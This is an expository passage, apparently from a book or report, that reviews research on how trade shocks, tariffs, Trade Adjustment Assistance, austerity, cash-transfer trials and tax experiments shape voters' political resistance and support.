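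Voters who wanted protection turned to the Republicans, even though more Republicans than Democrats had voted for NAFTA in the House. But NAFTA also needed the support of a Democratic president, Bill Clinton. The Democrats had been the more protectionist party in the 1970s and 1980s, and voters who had counted on them may have felt betrayed. Television news also covered NAFTA much more than the later opening to China, and Choi and colleagues suspect this is why the reaction to NAFTA was clearer. A shift in economic power may meet less organised resistance if no single vote or signature brings it about.

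In Europe, the nationalist right was the main political beneficiary. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007, using Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for Chinese competition in Europe. Regions that faced more of this competition shifted towards nationalist and radical-right parties. In a separate study, they found that British regions more exposed to Chinese competition voted more heavily to leave the European Union in 2016.

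The Brexit vote looks like redirected resistance, because leaving the European Union would not in itself keep out Chinese goods. The same may be true of American votes for conservative Republicans in 2010. The Republican Party had endorsed free trade since the 1950s, and many Tea Party supporters campaigned against immigration and affirmative action. These voters often did not aim their resistance at the companies that had closed their factories or the trade policy that had made closure profitable.

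### Trade or culture

Some researchers think social values and status explain populist support better than economic losses do. Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris argued in 2016 that populist parties drew much of their support from older and less educated people who disliked decades of change in social values. Diana Mutz followed American voters from 2012 to 2016 and found that changes in their own finances did little to predict who moved to Donald Trump. A sense that white Americans or the country as a whole were losing status was a better predictor.

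Some findings in the China shock studies support this view. Between 2004 and 2015, the share of non-Hispanic white Americans with conservative opinions rose from 22 to 35 per cent, while other Americans moved to the left. Job losses alone would not explain why white and minority areas moved in opposite directions after the same kind of shock. Choi and colleagues found that protectionist voters were more likely to leave the Democrats if they were white or held conservative social views. The shock's effect on presidential votes was also only about one percentage point, which leaves plenty of room for other causes.

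Culture alone does not easily explain why politics changed more in a furniture town than in a food-processing town with similar residents, or why Chinese exports to Germany and Japan help predict which American towns changed more. Nor does a general conservative trend explain why liberal Democrats gained in minority areas. In Colantone and Stanig's study of Brexit, neither the number of immigrants in a region nor the number of recent arrivals was associated with a higher Leave vote, though immigration from the newer EU member states in eastern Europe was.

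The researchers disagree partly because they studied different losses. Mutz looked at individuals' finances, whereas the trade studies examined what happened to whole towns. Colantone and Stanig found that people whose own jobs were fairly safe from imports also responded to the shock, as if they were voting on what happened to their region. Mutz also counted hostility to trade and to China as a sign of threatened status, but the sociologist Stephen Morgan objected that it could equally reflect material interests.

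The two explanations may work together. Economists have proposed that a loss of work makes people identify less with their class and more with their nation or ethnic group. They then ask for tariffs and lower immigration, and may even ask for less redistribution. Politicians who gain from such divisions have a reason to encourage them. Autor and colleagues could not separate this shift in identity from a simpler explanation, in which groups compete harder for public money when there is less of it. If the shift in identity is the right explanation, more redistribution would offer these voters something they wanted less after the loss of work.

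### Tariffs that won votes without creating jobs

In 2018 and 2019 President Trump raised average American tariffs on Chinese goods from 3.1 to 21 per cent, which was closer to what towns exposed to import competition had asked for. China raised its own tariffs in return. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) tracked jobs in protected areas until the end of 2023 and votes until 2024.

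The tariffs created hardly any jobs. The tariffs, foreign retaliation and $23 billion in payments to American farmers together raised the share of people in work by an estimated 0.06 percentage points in the average area, which is indistinguishable from zero. Protected industries sold more in dollar terms, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices. They increased their spending on machinery considerably more than their spending on wages.

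The same combination nevertheless raised the Republican share in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections by an average of 0.77 points compared with 2016. Autor and colleagues estimate that without it, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 and won Pennsylvania by only about 4,000 votes, but would still have won the presidency.

Studies of earlier elections found less electoral benefit from tariffs. Two found that foreign retaliation contributed to sizeable Republican losses in the 2018 midterms. Another found that votes lost through retaliation in 2020 offset most of those gained through protection. Autor and colleagues point out that these studies covered shorter periods and mostly used broader industry categories. In one of the midterm studies, the estimated harm from retaliation shrank when the analysis included the 2019 tariffs and used finer categories.

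### Income, protection or solidarity

Autor and colleagues found no sign that voters rewarded Trump because they wrongly believed the tariffs had made them richer. People in protected areas were no more likely than others to report that their household income had risen. In a national poll in August 2019, 80 per cent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60 per cent agreed that American consumers were paying for them. In a survey of Midwestern farmers, 76 per cent thought farmers were hurt most by China's retaliation, but only 30 per cent opposed the American tariffs.

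Autor and colleagues suggest that voters valued a president who confronted China on their behalf, whatever the trade war did to their income. As evidence, they estimate that the trade war raised the Republican vote by 1.07 points in areas where the China shock had been above the median, and by 0.46 points elsewhere. But the first group had also received more than twice as much tariff protection, which is close to the ratio between the two vote gains. The larger gain may therefore reflect only the extra protection, rather than a larger effect on votes from the same amount of protection.

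The case for solidarity therefore rests mostly on ruling out higher incomes. The survey covered income over the past year, but not whether people expected factories to return or thought the tariffs had saved jobs. A voter who had gained nothing by 2020 might still have hoped to, like the drivers in Hirschman's tunnel. However, the tariffs' effect on votes was no weaker once the 2024 election was included, by which time anyone hoping for new jobs had waited six years.

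Money did matter to some voters. Areas that received larger farm payments also swung further towards Trump, even after accounting for tariffs and retaliation. The payments came from a particular president while farmers were losing sales in the trade dispute, so recipients could see them as support as well as income. Shoppers had no such politician to credit for cheaper lamps and televisions, and many of them voted for tariffs that would raise the prices of these goods.

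The response to the tariffs also shows that people may reward a leader for taking their side even when they regain no bargaining power. Protected companies bought machines and raised prices, but workers in those towns were no better able to bargain with them. A government might therefore find it cheaper to calm people who are losing economic power by confronting a foreign rival than by compensating them.

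## Compensation for displaced workers

In the decades after the Second World War, most rich democracies lowered their trade barriers and spent more on unemployment benefits, pensions and health care. Many scholars came to believe that the spending had made free trade politically possible. The political scientist John Ruggie called this bargain "embedded liberalism" in 1982. According to Rickard (2015), in *Compensating the Losers*, Ruggie argued that governments could move towards free trade because they also spent more on the people it harmed.

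In standard economic models, the winners from trade gain more than the losers lose, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, as American consumers could have done after the China shock. Losers who were fully compensated and cared only about their incomes would have no reason to resist.

Early support came from comparisons between countries. In 1978 the political scientist David Cameron reported that, among 18 rich democracies, those that relied most on trade in 1960 had the fastest growth in government revenue over the next fifteen years. Twenty years later the economist Dani Rodrik found a similar link across more than a hundred countries, and argued that governments were insuring their people against the risks of world markets. But neither result shows that the spending reduced opposition to trade. Cameron himself argued that open economies tended to have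 concentrated industries, which strengthened unions and helped left-wing parties win office. If so, workers received welfare because they had leverage, and might have received it even if it did nothing to reconcile them to imports.

If welfare does make people more willing to accept trade, those who receive help should oppose imports less than similar people who do not, and opposition should rise when governments take the help away. General welfare spending is a poor test of the first prediction because, as Rickard points out, most of it has little to do with trade. Most of the best evidence comes from studies of a United States programme that paid only people who had lost work to foreign competition.

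### From petition to benefit

President Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, and new groups of workers could apply until 2022. A claim went through four stages:

1. Three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state agency sent a petition to the Department of Labor. The form asked for little more than names, addresses and phone numbers.
2. One of 20 to 30 investigators gathered evidence from the employer, its customers and others. The law allowed 40 days for this.
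3. The investigator certified the group if many of its members had lost their jobs or were about to, and if imports or a move of production abroad had been a major cause.
4. Each certified worker then applied separately for benefits, such as retraining with income support, help with moving costs, or a wage supplement for those who took a worse-paid job.

Kim and Pelc report in *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?* that workers filed 36,646 petitions covering 3.2 million people between 1990 and 2007. Investigators certified 93 per cent of petitioners from the clothing industry, the largest group, but only 11 per cent of those from business services. The law was then meant for people who made goods, and Congress did not fully open the programme to service workers until 2009.

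TAA was very small compared with the losses. In 2018 it had $667 million and covered about 77,000 workers, or roughly $8,700 each. That was about $5 per American household. Replacing all the pay lost to Chinese imports would have cost each household $150 to $700 a year, based on the range of job losses given earlier.

Many people who lost work to imports ended up on benefits other than Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Kim and Pelc cite an estimate by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker brought an area $8 more per resident in disability benefits and only 23 cents more in TAA. Most people who start receiving disability benefits stay on them for life. Kim and Pelc thought the TAA figure was too low, because the three economists had divided each state's TAA budget between areas according to unemployment payments. Using the addresses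 on TAA petitions instead, they found that TAA responded to imports 1.7 to 3.3 times as strongly, which would raise the figure to at most about 76 cents.

### Votes in Congress and at the polls

Politicians behaved as if compensation could buy consent. Congress created a special version of TAA to win votes for NAFTA. In 2002 it expanded the programme while renewing the president's "fast track" power to negotiate trade deals that Congress cannot amend. Senator Don Nickles, whom Rickard quotes, said the extra money was meant to win votes for the bill. Rickard also found that senators who favoured free trade were more likely to vote for extra TAA money if they represented more people in exporting industries. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution* (2014) examines votes on eleven trade agreements between 2003 and 2011. It estimates that when the TAA money a member of Congress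 could expect rose by one standard deviation, the member became about 3 percentage points more likely to vote in favour.

These studies show that compensation won over legislators. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) tested whether it also affected voters by comparing job losses recorded in TAA petitions with changes in the president's vote. President George W. Bush lost more support in 2004 where workers had lost jobs to foreign competition, especially through offshoring, than where they had lost jobs for other reasons. But the loss was smaller where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for TAA.

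*Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a summary from the journal's publisher, estimates that Bush lost 180,000 votes, or one for every seven jobs lost. The loss was modest nationally, at about 0.2 percentage points, but reached 4 points in the hardest-hit counties. Margalit, quoted by Good Authority, adds that Bush probably gained enough votes from trade's contribution to the national economy to offset the loss.

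Certification was not random, so something else could explain the weaker reaction. However, the most obvious bias would work against Margalit's result. Investigators should have approved more petitions where imports were plainly to blame, which is also where voters should have been angriest. A more serious problem is that Margalit uses the petitions to measure both the harm and the help. If workers in some places had never heard of TAA, their job losses would be missing from the data.

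People who vote against the president may also not be trying to stop imports. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc (2021) mapped demands for trade protection across the United States, which are closer to resistance in the strict sense. Among counties facing similar trade shocks, those with a history of successful TAA petitions made fewer demands for protection. The same was true within the steel industry, which often asks for tariffs.

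This is the most direct evidence that compensation dampened resistance, but it may have done so by breaking up the group that would have resisted rather than by making its members content. Retraining and moving grants help people leave an industry. If a town's steelworkers become nurses or move away, fewer people are left to demand steel tariffs.

Kim and Pelc also describe how American shoe manufacturers asked for protection from imports in 1976. Five of the six members of the US International Trade Commission recommended tariffs or quotas, but President Gerald Ford refused and offered the industry's workers TAA instead. The offer only delayed protection until 1977, when President Jimmy Carter negotiated limits on shoe imports from Taiwan and South Korea.

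Evidence on individuals gives less support to the idea that trade layoffs change votes. *Free Trade Attitudes and the Vote* (Hertling and Bisbee, 2023) used a survey of the same Americans in 2011, 2016 and 2020. People became more protectionist when more workers near them lost jobs to trade, but this had little or no effect on how they voted for president. If so, TAA had little voter reaction to prevent. But an effect as small as Margalit's would be hard to detect in a survey of 5,900 people, since 0.2 per cent of them is about 12 people.

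### Too little, too late

Perhaps a bigger TAA programme could have won more consent. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones, and found that workers who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. TAA was therefore worth having, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade, and most people who lost work to imports never got into the programme.

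The programme also failed to keep up with the China shock. Kim and Pelc (2020), in *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?*, found that imports rose far faster than petitions. Between the 1990s and the 2000s, the share of workers petitioning fell in 43 per cent of local areas, and the link between an area's exposure to imports and its petitions weakened by about half. In 2016 the areas where TAA had responded least were more likely to shift towards Donald Trump. *Trump and trade* also finds that TAA benefits were associated with less support for Trump in the Republican primaries and the general election.

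Both results are correlations, and places where workers petition readily may differ in other ways, such as having stronger local organisations. The supplement to *How Responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?* shows that the link with the 2016 vote held across counties after controlling for state union membership. The link was weaker across commuting zones, the larger areas for which the study measured imports, and in one version it was indistinguishable from zero.

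Delay is easier to study because how long workers waited depended largely on chance. In 2009 the average decision took 153 days, almost four times the legal limit. Officials assigned petitions to investigators mainly based on availability and knowledge of the industry, and some investigators were much slower than others. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, used these differences to separate the effect of waiting from the effects of a place's other characteristics.

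They analysed 56,777 petitions and 192 investigators. For each petition they estimated:

days taken = investigator's usual pace + year + industry + state + features of the petition + chance

Suppose two similar factories close in two similar counties, and one county's petition goes to an investigator who takes 120 days longer than the other's. This is the actual gap between investigators at the 25th and 75th percentiles of speed. The workers did not cause the delay, so if voters in the county with the slower investigator later turn more strongly against the government, the delay is a likely reason. Balcazar and Lee averaged the investigators' usual pace for each county, giving more weight to petitions that covered more workers, and compared the result with the county's vote.

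In counties where unions were strongest, about 100 days of extra delay raised the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote by roughly 3 percentage points compared with 2008 or 2012. The effect was greater where unions were stronger, probably because members told each other how long people were waiting. In surveys, delays also made union members approve less of the president and support American involvement abroad less, but had no such effect on other respondents.

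The random element makes this the strongest design among the TAA studies, but 3 points is a surprisingly large effect for a programme that reached so few people. The estimated effect of the China shock on presidential votes was only about 1 point. The study also compares quick help with slow help, so it cannot show what would have happened without the programme.

The effect was about the same whether investigators eventually approved or rejected the petitions. If voters had cared only about the money, approval should have made a difference. In a second survey, delays reduced trust in government and made people more likely to think it wasted money, but did not clearly change their views on trade or immigration. Voters may therefore have been punishing a government that seemed not to care about them rather than trying to stop imports. Trump was also the candidate of the party out of power,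 so a vote for him could have been a vote against free trade, the party in office, or both.

### Help that few people had heard of

People cannot feel compensated by a programme they do not know about. In their working paper on how workers receive compensation, Kim and Pelc quote The Economist's view that most Americans had never heard of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). They scored members of Congress by their votes and speeches on the programme, and found that districts with more hostile members filed fewer petitions after similar trade shocks, even when comparing members of the same party. The effect was greatest for petitions from workers, who had less expert help than unions or companies. People in districts with supportive members also searched Google for the programme more often.

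Workers may also have avoided TAA because they were ashamed to take it. Hostile speeches could reduce petitions by making the benefit seem like charity or a waste of money. The search data fit ignorance better than shame, and it would be odd for workers to avoid a retraining grant out of shame and then accept disability benefits. But none of these studies measured shame directly, so it remains the least tested explanation.

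Low awareness of the program also limits what the TAA studies can show about compensation in general, because people would be much more likely to notice a yearly payment to every adult.

### Paying for the wrong loss

Compensation may also fail because it replaces lost income but not lost status. In 2019, the political scientist Jane Gingrich examined whether government help had changed how people voted when automation threatened their jobs. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, Gingrich concluded that benefits had done little to win these voters back from right-wing populist parties. Automation lowers workers' income, which tends to move them to the left, but it also lowers their status, which moves them to the populist right. Benefits help only with the lost income, so Gingrich suggested that governments should try to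 create new economic winners instead of just compensating the losers.

The finding counts against the simplest version of embedded liberalism, in which generous welfare protects a country from a backlash. But governments do not choose their welfare policies at random, and populist parties might have done even better without the benefits.

Evidence from Spain suggests that some workers want protection from technological change itself. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed workers there about new technology in the workplace, and most thought its effects were positive. The worried minority were no more likely than others to want compensation, but were more likely to want the government to slow the technology down. In an experiment within the survey, prompting people to think about technological change at work also produced little extra demand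 for compensation.

Wanting the government to slow a technology is much closer to resistance than wanting a benefit is. The Spanish result also differs from Wu's in the United States, where people reminded of automation mostly turned against immigration or imports instead. Automation was not yet a major political issue in Spain at the time of the survey, so politicians had given people fewer other things to oppose.

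Kim and Pelc found fewer demands for protection where workers had received compensation. Gallego and colleagues' results may differ because the Spanish workers were choosing between policies they had not experienced, and most of them still had jobs to protect. Someone whose factory has already closed may find a retraining grant more useful than a tariff. Compensation may therefore do more to reduce demands for protection when workers receive it after a loss than when it is promised to people who still hope to prevent one.

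### Benefit cuts and the Brexit vote

Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) suggests that taking money away from people who had lost status mattered politically, which is some evidence against the view that money could not calm them. From 2010 the British government cut a wide range of benefits. One cut, which opponents called the bedroom tax, reduced housing benefit from 2013 for working-age social housing tenants with a spare room. They lost 14 per cent of the benefit for one extra bedroom and 25 per cent for two or more.

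Fetzer compared districts before and after the cuts and followed individuals over time. Support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more where residents lost more in benefits. Tenants who faced the bedroom tax were more likely to shift towards the party and to fall behind on their rent. Fetzer concluded that Remain might have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts. Leave won by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent, so a shift of 2 points would have reversed the result.

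The districts that lost the most from the cuts had the most people on benefits, and many had been in economic decline for decades, so anger might have grown there after 2010 even without the cuts. Still, Baccini and Sattler (2020) describe a similar pattern, in which spending cuts push economically vulnerable voters towards populists and barely affect those doing well.

Gingrich and Fetzer can both be right. People may take benefits for granted, so a generous welfare state earns little gratitude, but they notice a cut because a letter tells them how much they are losing. Existing benefits may also have been holding back some anger, which would show only once the government cut them. If so, compensation delays resistance for as long as the payments last. In the British case, anger also seems to have been redirected, since the government in London cut the benefits and many of the people affected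 voted to leave the EU.

### What happened to the American programme

Compensation is worth less to people who doubt it will last, the commitment problem Acemoglu and Robinson described. A trade agreement stays in force until a government withdraws from it, but Congress had to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) every few years. Some TAA supporters used the need for renewal to resist trade. In June 2015 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, urged Democrats in the House of Representatives to vote against renewing TAA, because its defeat would also block fast track. The House rejected the programme by 302 votes to 126. The unions were willing to lose the compensation to stop the trade deals it was helping to pass. Congress approved both measures later that month.

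The 2015 law also set an end date for TAA. Congress did not extend the program, which began to shut down on 1 July 2022. Workers already receiving benefits could keep them, but new groups cannot join (Congressional Research Service, 2025). U.S. Department of Labor figures show TAA's budget falling from $634 million in 2021 to $50 million in 2026. NAFTA's successor and most other American trade agreements remained in force.

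In March 2026 Representative Linda Sánchez proposed reviving the programme, as her office announced in *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026). All 29 sponsors were Democrats, and LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists the bill as in committee. In October Ron Wyden and three other senators introduced a broader bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*. It would guarantee at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, pay wages during retraining and create a jobseeker's allowance. Ordinary unemployment benefits do not depend on whether imports caused a layoff, so workers do not have to wait for an investigation into the cause.

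## Field experiments on cash, taxes and political demands

Programmes like Trade Adjustment Assistance pay people who have just suffered a loss, so how they vote afterwards reflects both the loss and the payment. The effects of oil money are just as hard to separate from other differences between countries. Since the 2000s, economists and political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of money by studying cases where chance, or something close to it, decides who receives a payment or pays a tax.

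None of these trials took power away from anyone while paying them. Suppose researchers could measure resistance in four groups of towns:

| | Town keeps its control | Town loses control |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | A | C |
| Payment | B | D |

The cash trials estimate B − A, the effect of money on people whose position has not otherwise changed. Whether money blunts resistance to a loss of control depends on D − C. The two differences could differ greatly, because the towns in group A have little to resist, so money can't reduce resistance much there. The trials can still test some of the ways a gain is supposed to blunt resistance, such as contentment, gratitude to the giver and the absence of a tax bill.

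### A thousand dollars a month from a charity

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes a trial in which non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they enrolled and came from about ten counties each in Illinois and Texas. Their average household income was a little under $30,000.

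Two of the researchers, Elizabeth Rhodes and David Broockman, explained the design on the podcast Why Is This Happening? They recruited people for "$50 or more" a month and drew lots only after everyone had enrolled. The comparison group received $50 so that its members would keep answering surveys. In earlier trials, people who received nothing often stopped responding, and those who remained were no longer comparable with the recipients.

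Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the comparison group, which received $50 a month. Including the payments, recipients were still about $9,600 a year better off than that group.

In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) tested whether the cash transfers changed recipients' politics. They took voter registration and turnout from official records, and used surveys to measure trust in government, polarisation, support for democracy and views on policy. They set out their approach in advance in a plan for *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, which makes it harder to report only the interesting results. The team also interviewed 156 participants about every six months.

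The money had almost no effect on recipients' politics. They were no more or less likely to vote, follow politics or trust the government, and their party loyalties stayed the same. In the interviews, nearly all said the money had not affected their political involvement. Those who had become more active mostly credited something else, such as a politically active friend they had met while volunteering at a clinic.

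Broockman and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout. They could rule out an effect as large as the turnout gap between richer and poorer Americans would predict, but smaller effects are harder to exclude. With groups of 1,000 and 2,000 people, a simple comparison of turnout has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points either way. Adjusting for whether people voted before the trial would narrow the margin, but the study could still miss an effect of one or two points.

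The exceptions were small. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards their state's governor, and about 2 points warmer, on a scale from 0 to 100, towards their own and other racial groups. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood feel kinder towards everyone, including politicians who had nothing to do with the money. That doesn't fully explain why the effect on governors was larger in Illinois and in states with Democratic governors. Feeling 2 points warmer towards a politician is also a much smaller effect than a 2-point gain in votes, especially if turnout stays the same.

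There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, and they seemed slightly more supportive of work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Broockman suggested two possible reasons on the podcast. Recipients may have wanted to show the interviewers that they were not people who would misuse the money, or they may have credited their own effort for what the money had helped them do.

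Recipients in this trial did not withdraw from politics or become noticeably more satisfied with how the country was run. If contentment alone made people politically passive, the trial should have shown some sign of it, because the payments were large and regular and the researchers checked that recipients knew the government was not involved. But recipients were not organising against anything when the payments began, and they knew the money would stop after three years.

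In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count at least 122 pilots in the United States, with more than 40,000 recipients. Their review covers employment, however, and the OpenResearch trial remains unusual for how closely it followed its recipients' politics.

### Recipients who credited the government

In 2005 a left-wing government took office in Uruguay for the first time and started PANES, a temporary emergency programme for the poorest households. It paid them a monthly sum worth roughly half their previously reported earnings. Officials gave each applicant household a poverty score based on its characteristics, and households above a cut-off received the money.

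Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, used the eligibility cut-off in place of random assignment. Households that barely qualified should be almost identical to those that barely missed out, so any large political difference between them probably came from the programme. According to IDP's *How do transfer policies affect support for the Government?*, the sample contained 2,232 families. Those who had received PANES were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. An earlier draft had estimated 21 to 28 points, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the analysis.

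The support outlasted the payments, so recipients were not simply backing the government to keep the money coming, although they may have hoped for a new programme. Manacorda and colleagues think voters know little about what politicians want and infer it from policies. In their view, poor households that receive a cheque learn that this government cares about people like them, and this remains useful to know after the cheques stop.

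Gratitude of this kind could lower resistance if the government making the payments is also taking power away, but Uruguay's government was not doing that. Poor voters who came to favour a party that had helped them were arguably using their political influence rather than giving it up. The survey measured which government they preferred, but not whether they had stopped making demands.

Mexico's larger programme, Progresa, brought the ruling party no such gain in votes. It paid poor rural families who kept their children in school and took them for health checks. The government chose at random which villages to enrol first, and the political scientist Ana De La O reported that turnout and the ruling party's vote in 2000 were higher in those villages. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, corrected the data, repeated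 the analysis and found no effect on support for the ruling party. They also ran their own experiment on Seguro Popular, a health insurance scheme for people without cover, and again found no effect.

Both schemes had fixed rules about who qualified and support from all the main parties. Imai and colleagues point out that it would be odd for voters to reward one party for a benefit it could not give or withhold at will, or for opposition legislators to approve a law that lost them votes. The result in Brazil falls somewhere in between. *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* reports that an expansion of cash payments there gave the president's party a small advantage that soon faded, and raised turnout at the next presidential election.

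Whether people know who is helping them can affect how they vote. During the Depression, the Works Progress Administration hired unemployed Americans directly, while the Public Works Administration subsidised jobs with private employers. Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, found that the direct hiring won votes for the Democrats, who had created both programmes, but the subsidised jobs had no detectable effect.

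### Payments that made people more independent

In 2008 Uganda's government invited groups of young people in the north to apply for grants to start small businesses. Of 535 eligible groups, it chose 265 at random and gave them nearly $400 per person, about a year's income for the typical member. Four years later, employment was 17 per cent higher and earnings were 38 per cent higher among the recipients than among the groups not chosen.

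Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018), in *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?*, found that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party, and slightly more likely to campaign and vote for the opposition. In Uruguay, by contrast, gratitude seemed to benefit the ruling party. They give three possible explanations for their result.

- Recipients may have credited someone else, such as the foreign donors who helped fund the programme. This would explain why the ruling party gained nothing, but not why the opposition did.
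- They had to form groups to apply, and people who meet regularly may start to discuss politics.
- They may have become less dependent on the ruling party. Poor voters in Uganda often receive small gifts and favours in exchange for political support. Someone with a tailoring business can afford to lose these.

In an abstract of their 2017 working paper, Blattman and colleagues emphasized independence most and noted that people with higher incomes were more likely to back the opposition. In the published article, they list all three explanations without choosing between them. Independence is still the most interesting one here, because it means a material gain can increase people's leverage, as a cow or a nearby factory job did for English farm labourers in 1830.

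The grant was a single payment for tools and training, which probably matters because nobody could threaten to stop it once the groups had the money. A government that makes monthly payments can threaten to end them, so recipients may become more dependent on it even as their income rises.

Even a monthly payment from the state can give people more independence if officials have no say over who keeps it. From January 2017 to December 2018, Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people. This was about what they would have received in unemployment benefits, but they did not have to look for work and they kept the money if they found a job. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, compared the recipients' official voting records with those of 173,222 other unemployed people. In local elections, turnout was 36 per cent in the comparison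 group and about 3 percentage points higher among recipients. Among people who vote only sometimes, the difference was 6 to 8 points. The effect persisted in a national election after the payments had ended.

Extra money does not seem to explain the rise in turnout. Only recipients who found a job ended up with more income than they would otherwise have had, and their turnout did not rise. The increase came from those who stayed unemployed, whose income had hardly changed but who no longer faced sanctions from the benefits office. Finding a job was not random, so Hirvonen and colleagues treat this comparison with caution. In surveys, recipients also had more trust in the political system and more confidence that it responded to people like them.

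Other evidence on cash and turnout is mixed. Hirvonen and colleagues cite a study by Loeffler that found Alaska's yearly dividend increases voting. But in a natural experiment with oil-funded monthly payments in the 1970s, people whose first payment came before an election were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote than those whose first payment came afterwards. This is consistent with oil money making people politically passive, but lower turnout does not show that people accept a loss of power.

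### Credit, independence or size

The five programmes differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them can show which difference matters.

| Programme | Payment | Whom recipients could credit | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, United States | $1,000 a month, on average household incomes just under $30,000 a year | A charity | Almost none |
| PANES, Uruguay | About half of earlier household income each month | A new government | 11 to 13 points more support for the government |
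| Progresa and Seguro Popular, Mexico | Regular cash; health insurance | Schemes that all the main parties supported | No gain for the ruling party |
| Business grants, Uganda | Nearly $400 once, about a year's income | The government, donors or themselves | Slightly more support for the opposition |
| Basic income, Finland | €560 a month, mostly in place of other benefits | A state experiment with cross-party support | Turnout up about 3 points |

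The size of the payments explains little of the difference in their political effects. The American and Uruguayan payments were both very large relative to recipients' previous incomes, but only the Uruguayan payments changed recipients' politics much. In Finland, most recipients gained little or no income, but they still voted more.

Whether people credit the government explains more of the results. The government gained support where people could easily see that it was responsible for the money, but not where a charity paid or where every party had backed the scheme. The farm payments of 2018 and 2019 also fit, because farmers could tell which president was responsible for them. Uganda is the exception, unless recipients did credit the donors. Recipients' independence is a better explanation there, and may also be part of the explanation in Finland.

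Politicians help shape whom people credit for a benefit by arguing over what it means. The United States introduced food stamps county by county during the 1960s and 1970s. Avenancio-Leon, Howard and Mullins (2026), in *Dissecting Racial Politicization*, find that exposure to the programme made Black voters more likely to register and vote as Democrats, while among white voters it helped the Republicans. These effects lasted for at least half a century. Avenancio-Leon and colleagues argue that parties can gain by deliberately politicising how voters see a policy, and find signs of this in congressional speeches from the years when the programme was spreading.

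So the same benefit can push two groups of voters in opposite directions, and an average across both might show no effect. The food stamp results also suggest that three years may be too short to judge a payment's political effects. No party had campaigned for or against the OpenResearch payments by the time the trial ended, but parties surely would if a government paid every adult.

Like the comparisons of German constituencies and American towns, these studies would miss any change that affected everyone equally. The American recipients were also scattered across about twenty counties, so the trial can't show what would happen if everyone in a town received $1,000 a month. Neighbours might talk about the payments, form an association to defend them, or see less point in joining a union.

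### Asking people to pay tax

Experiments can also test the rentier-state claim that lightly taxed people demand less of a say in government, which is hard to judge by comparing countries. *Building State and Citizen*, an early draft by the economist Jonathan Weigel, explains that this is partly because rulers sometimes extend the vote to justify raising taxes, in which case political participation leads to taxation rather than the other way round.

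Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran one of the first experiments on the question, as part of a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people in Indonesia. Paler varied whether participants thought about public money as taxes or as a windfall, and what information they received about it. A summary from the Center for Global Development reports that people were more willing to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes. Punishing a government is closer to resistance than anything the cash trials measured. Other researchers later reran Paler's analysis on the original data and, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked. This tested only the calculations, as nobody has repeated the campaign with new participants.

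The participants in Indonesia thought about taxes but did not pay a new one. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, started collecting property tax from people, most of whom the state had never registered or asked for formal taxes. Weigel persuaded the government to choose at random which neighbourhoods collectors would visit, and *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies 356 neighbourhoods. Where collectors went, 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere.

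People engaged more with the state when it taxed them. Weigel measured whether people attended a town hall meeting with the government or submitted an evaluation of its performance. The share who did was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, a rise of 31 per cent, which implies an increase from around 16 to 21 per cent. Taking part cost the average person as much as their household earned in a day. This result was not obvious in advance. In a post for the World Bank, Weigel notes that each person bears the burden of their own political action while everyone shares the benefits, so many people might prefer to leave it to their neighbours. They might also have avoided the state altogether once it tried to tax them.

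Few people paid the tax, so paying it cannot easily explain the whole effect. If only the extra 11.5 per cent who paid had changed their behaviour, participation among them would have had to rise by more than 40 percentage points. More likely, the collectors' visits also affected people who never paid. Weigel found that residents of taxed neighbourhoods thought the provincial government had more revenue, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater duty to provide public services. They may therefore have thought it more worthwhile to make demands on the government.

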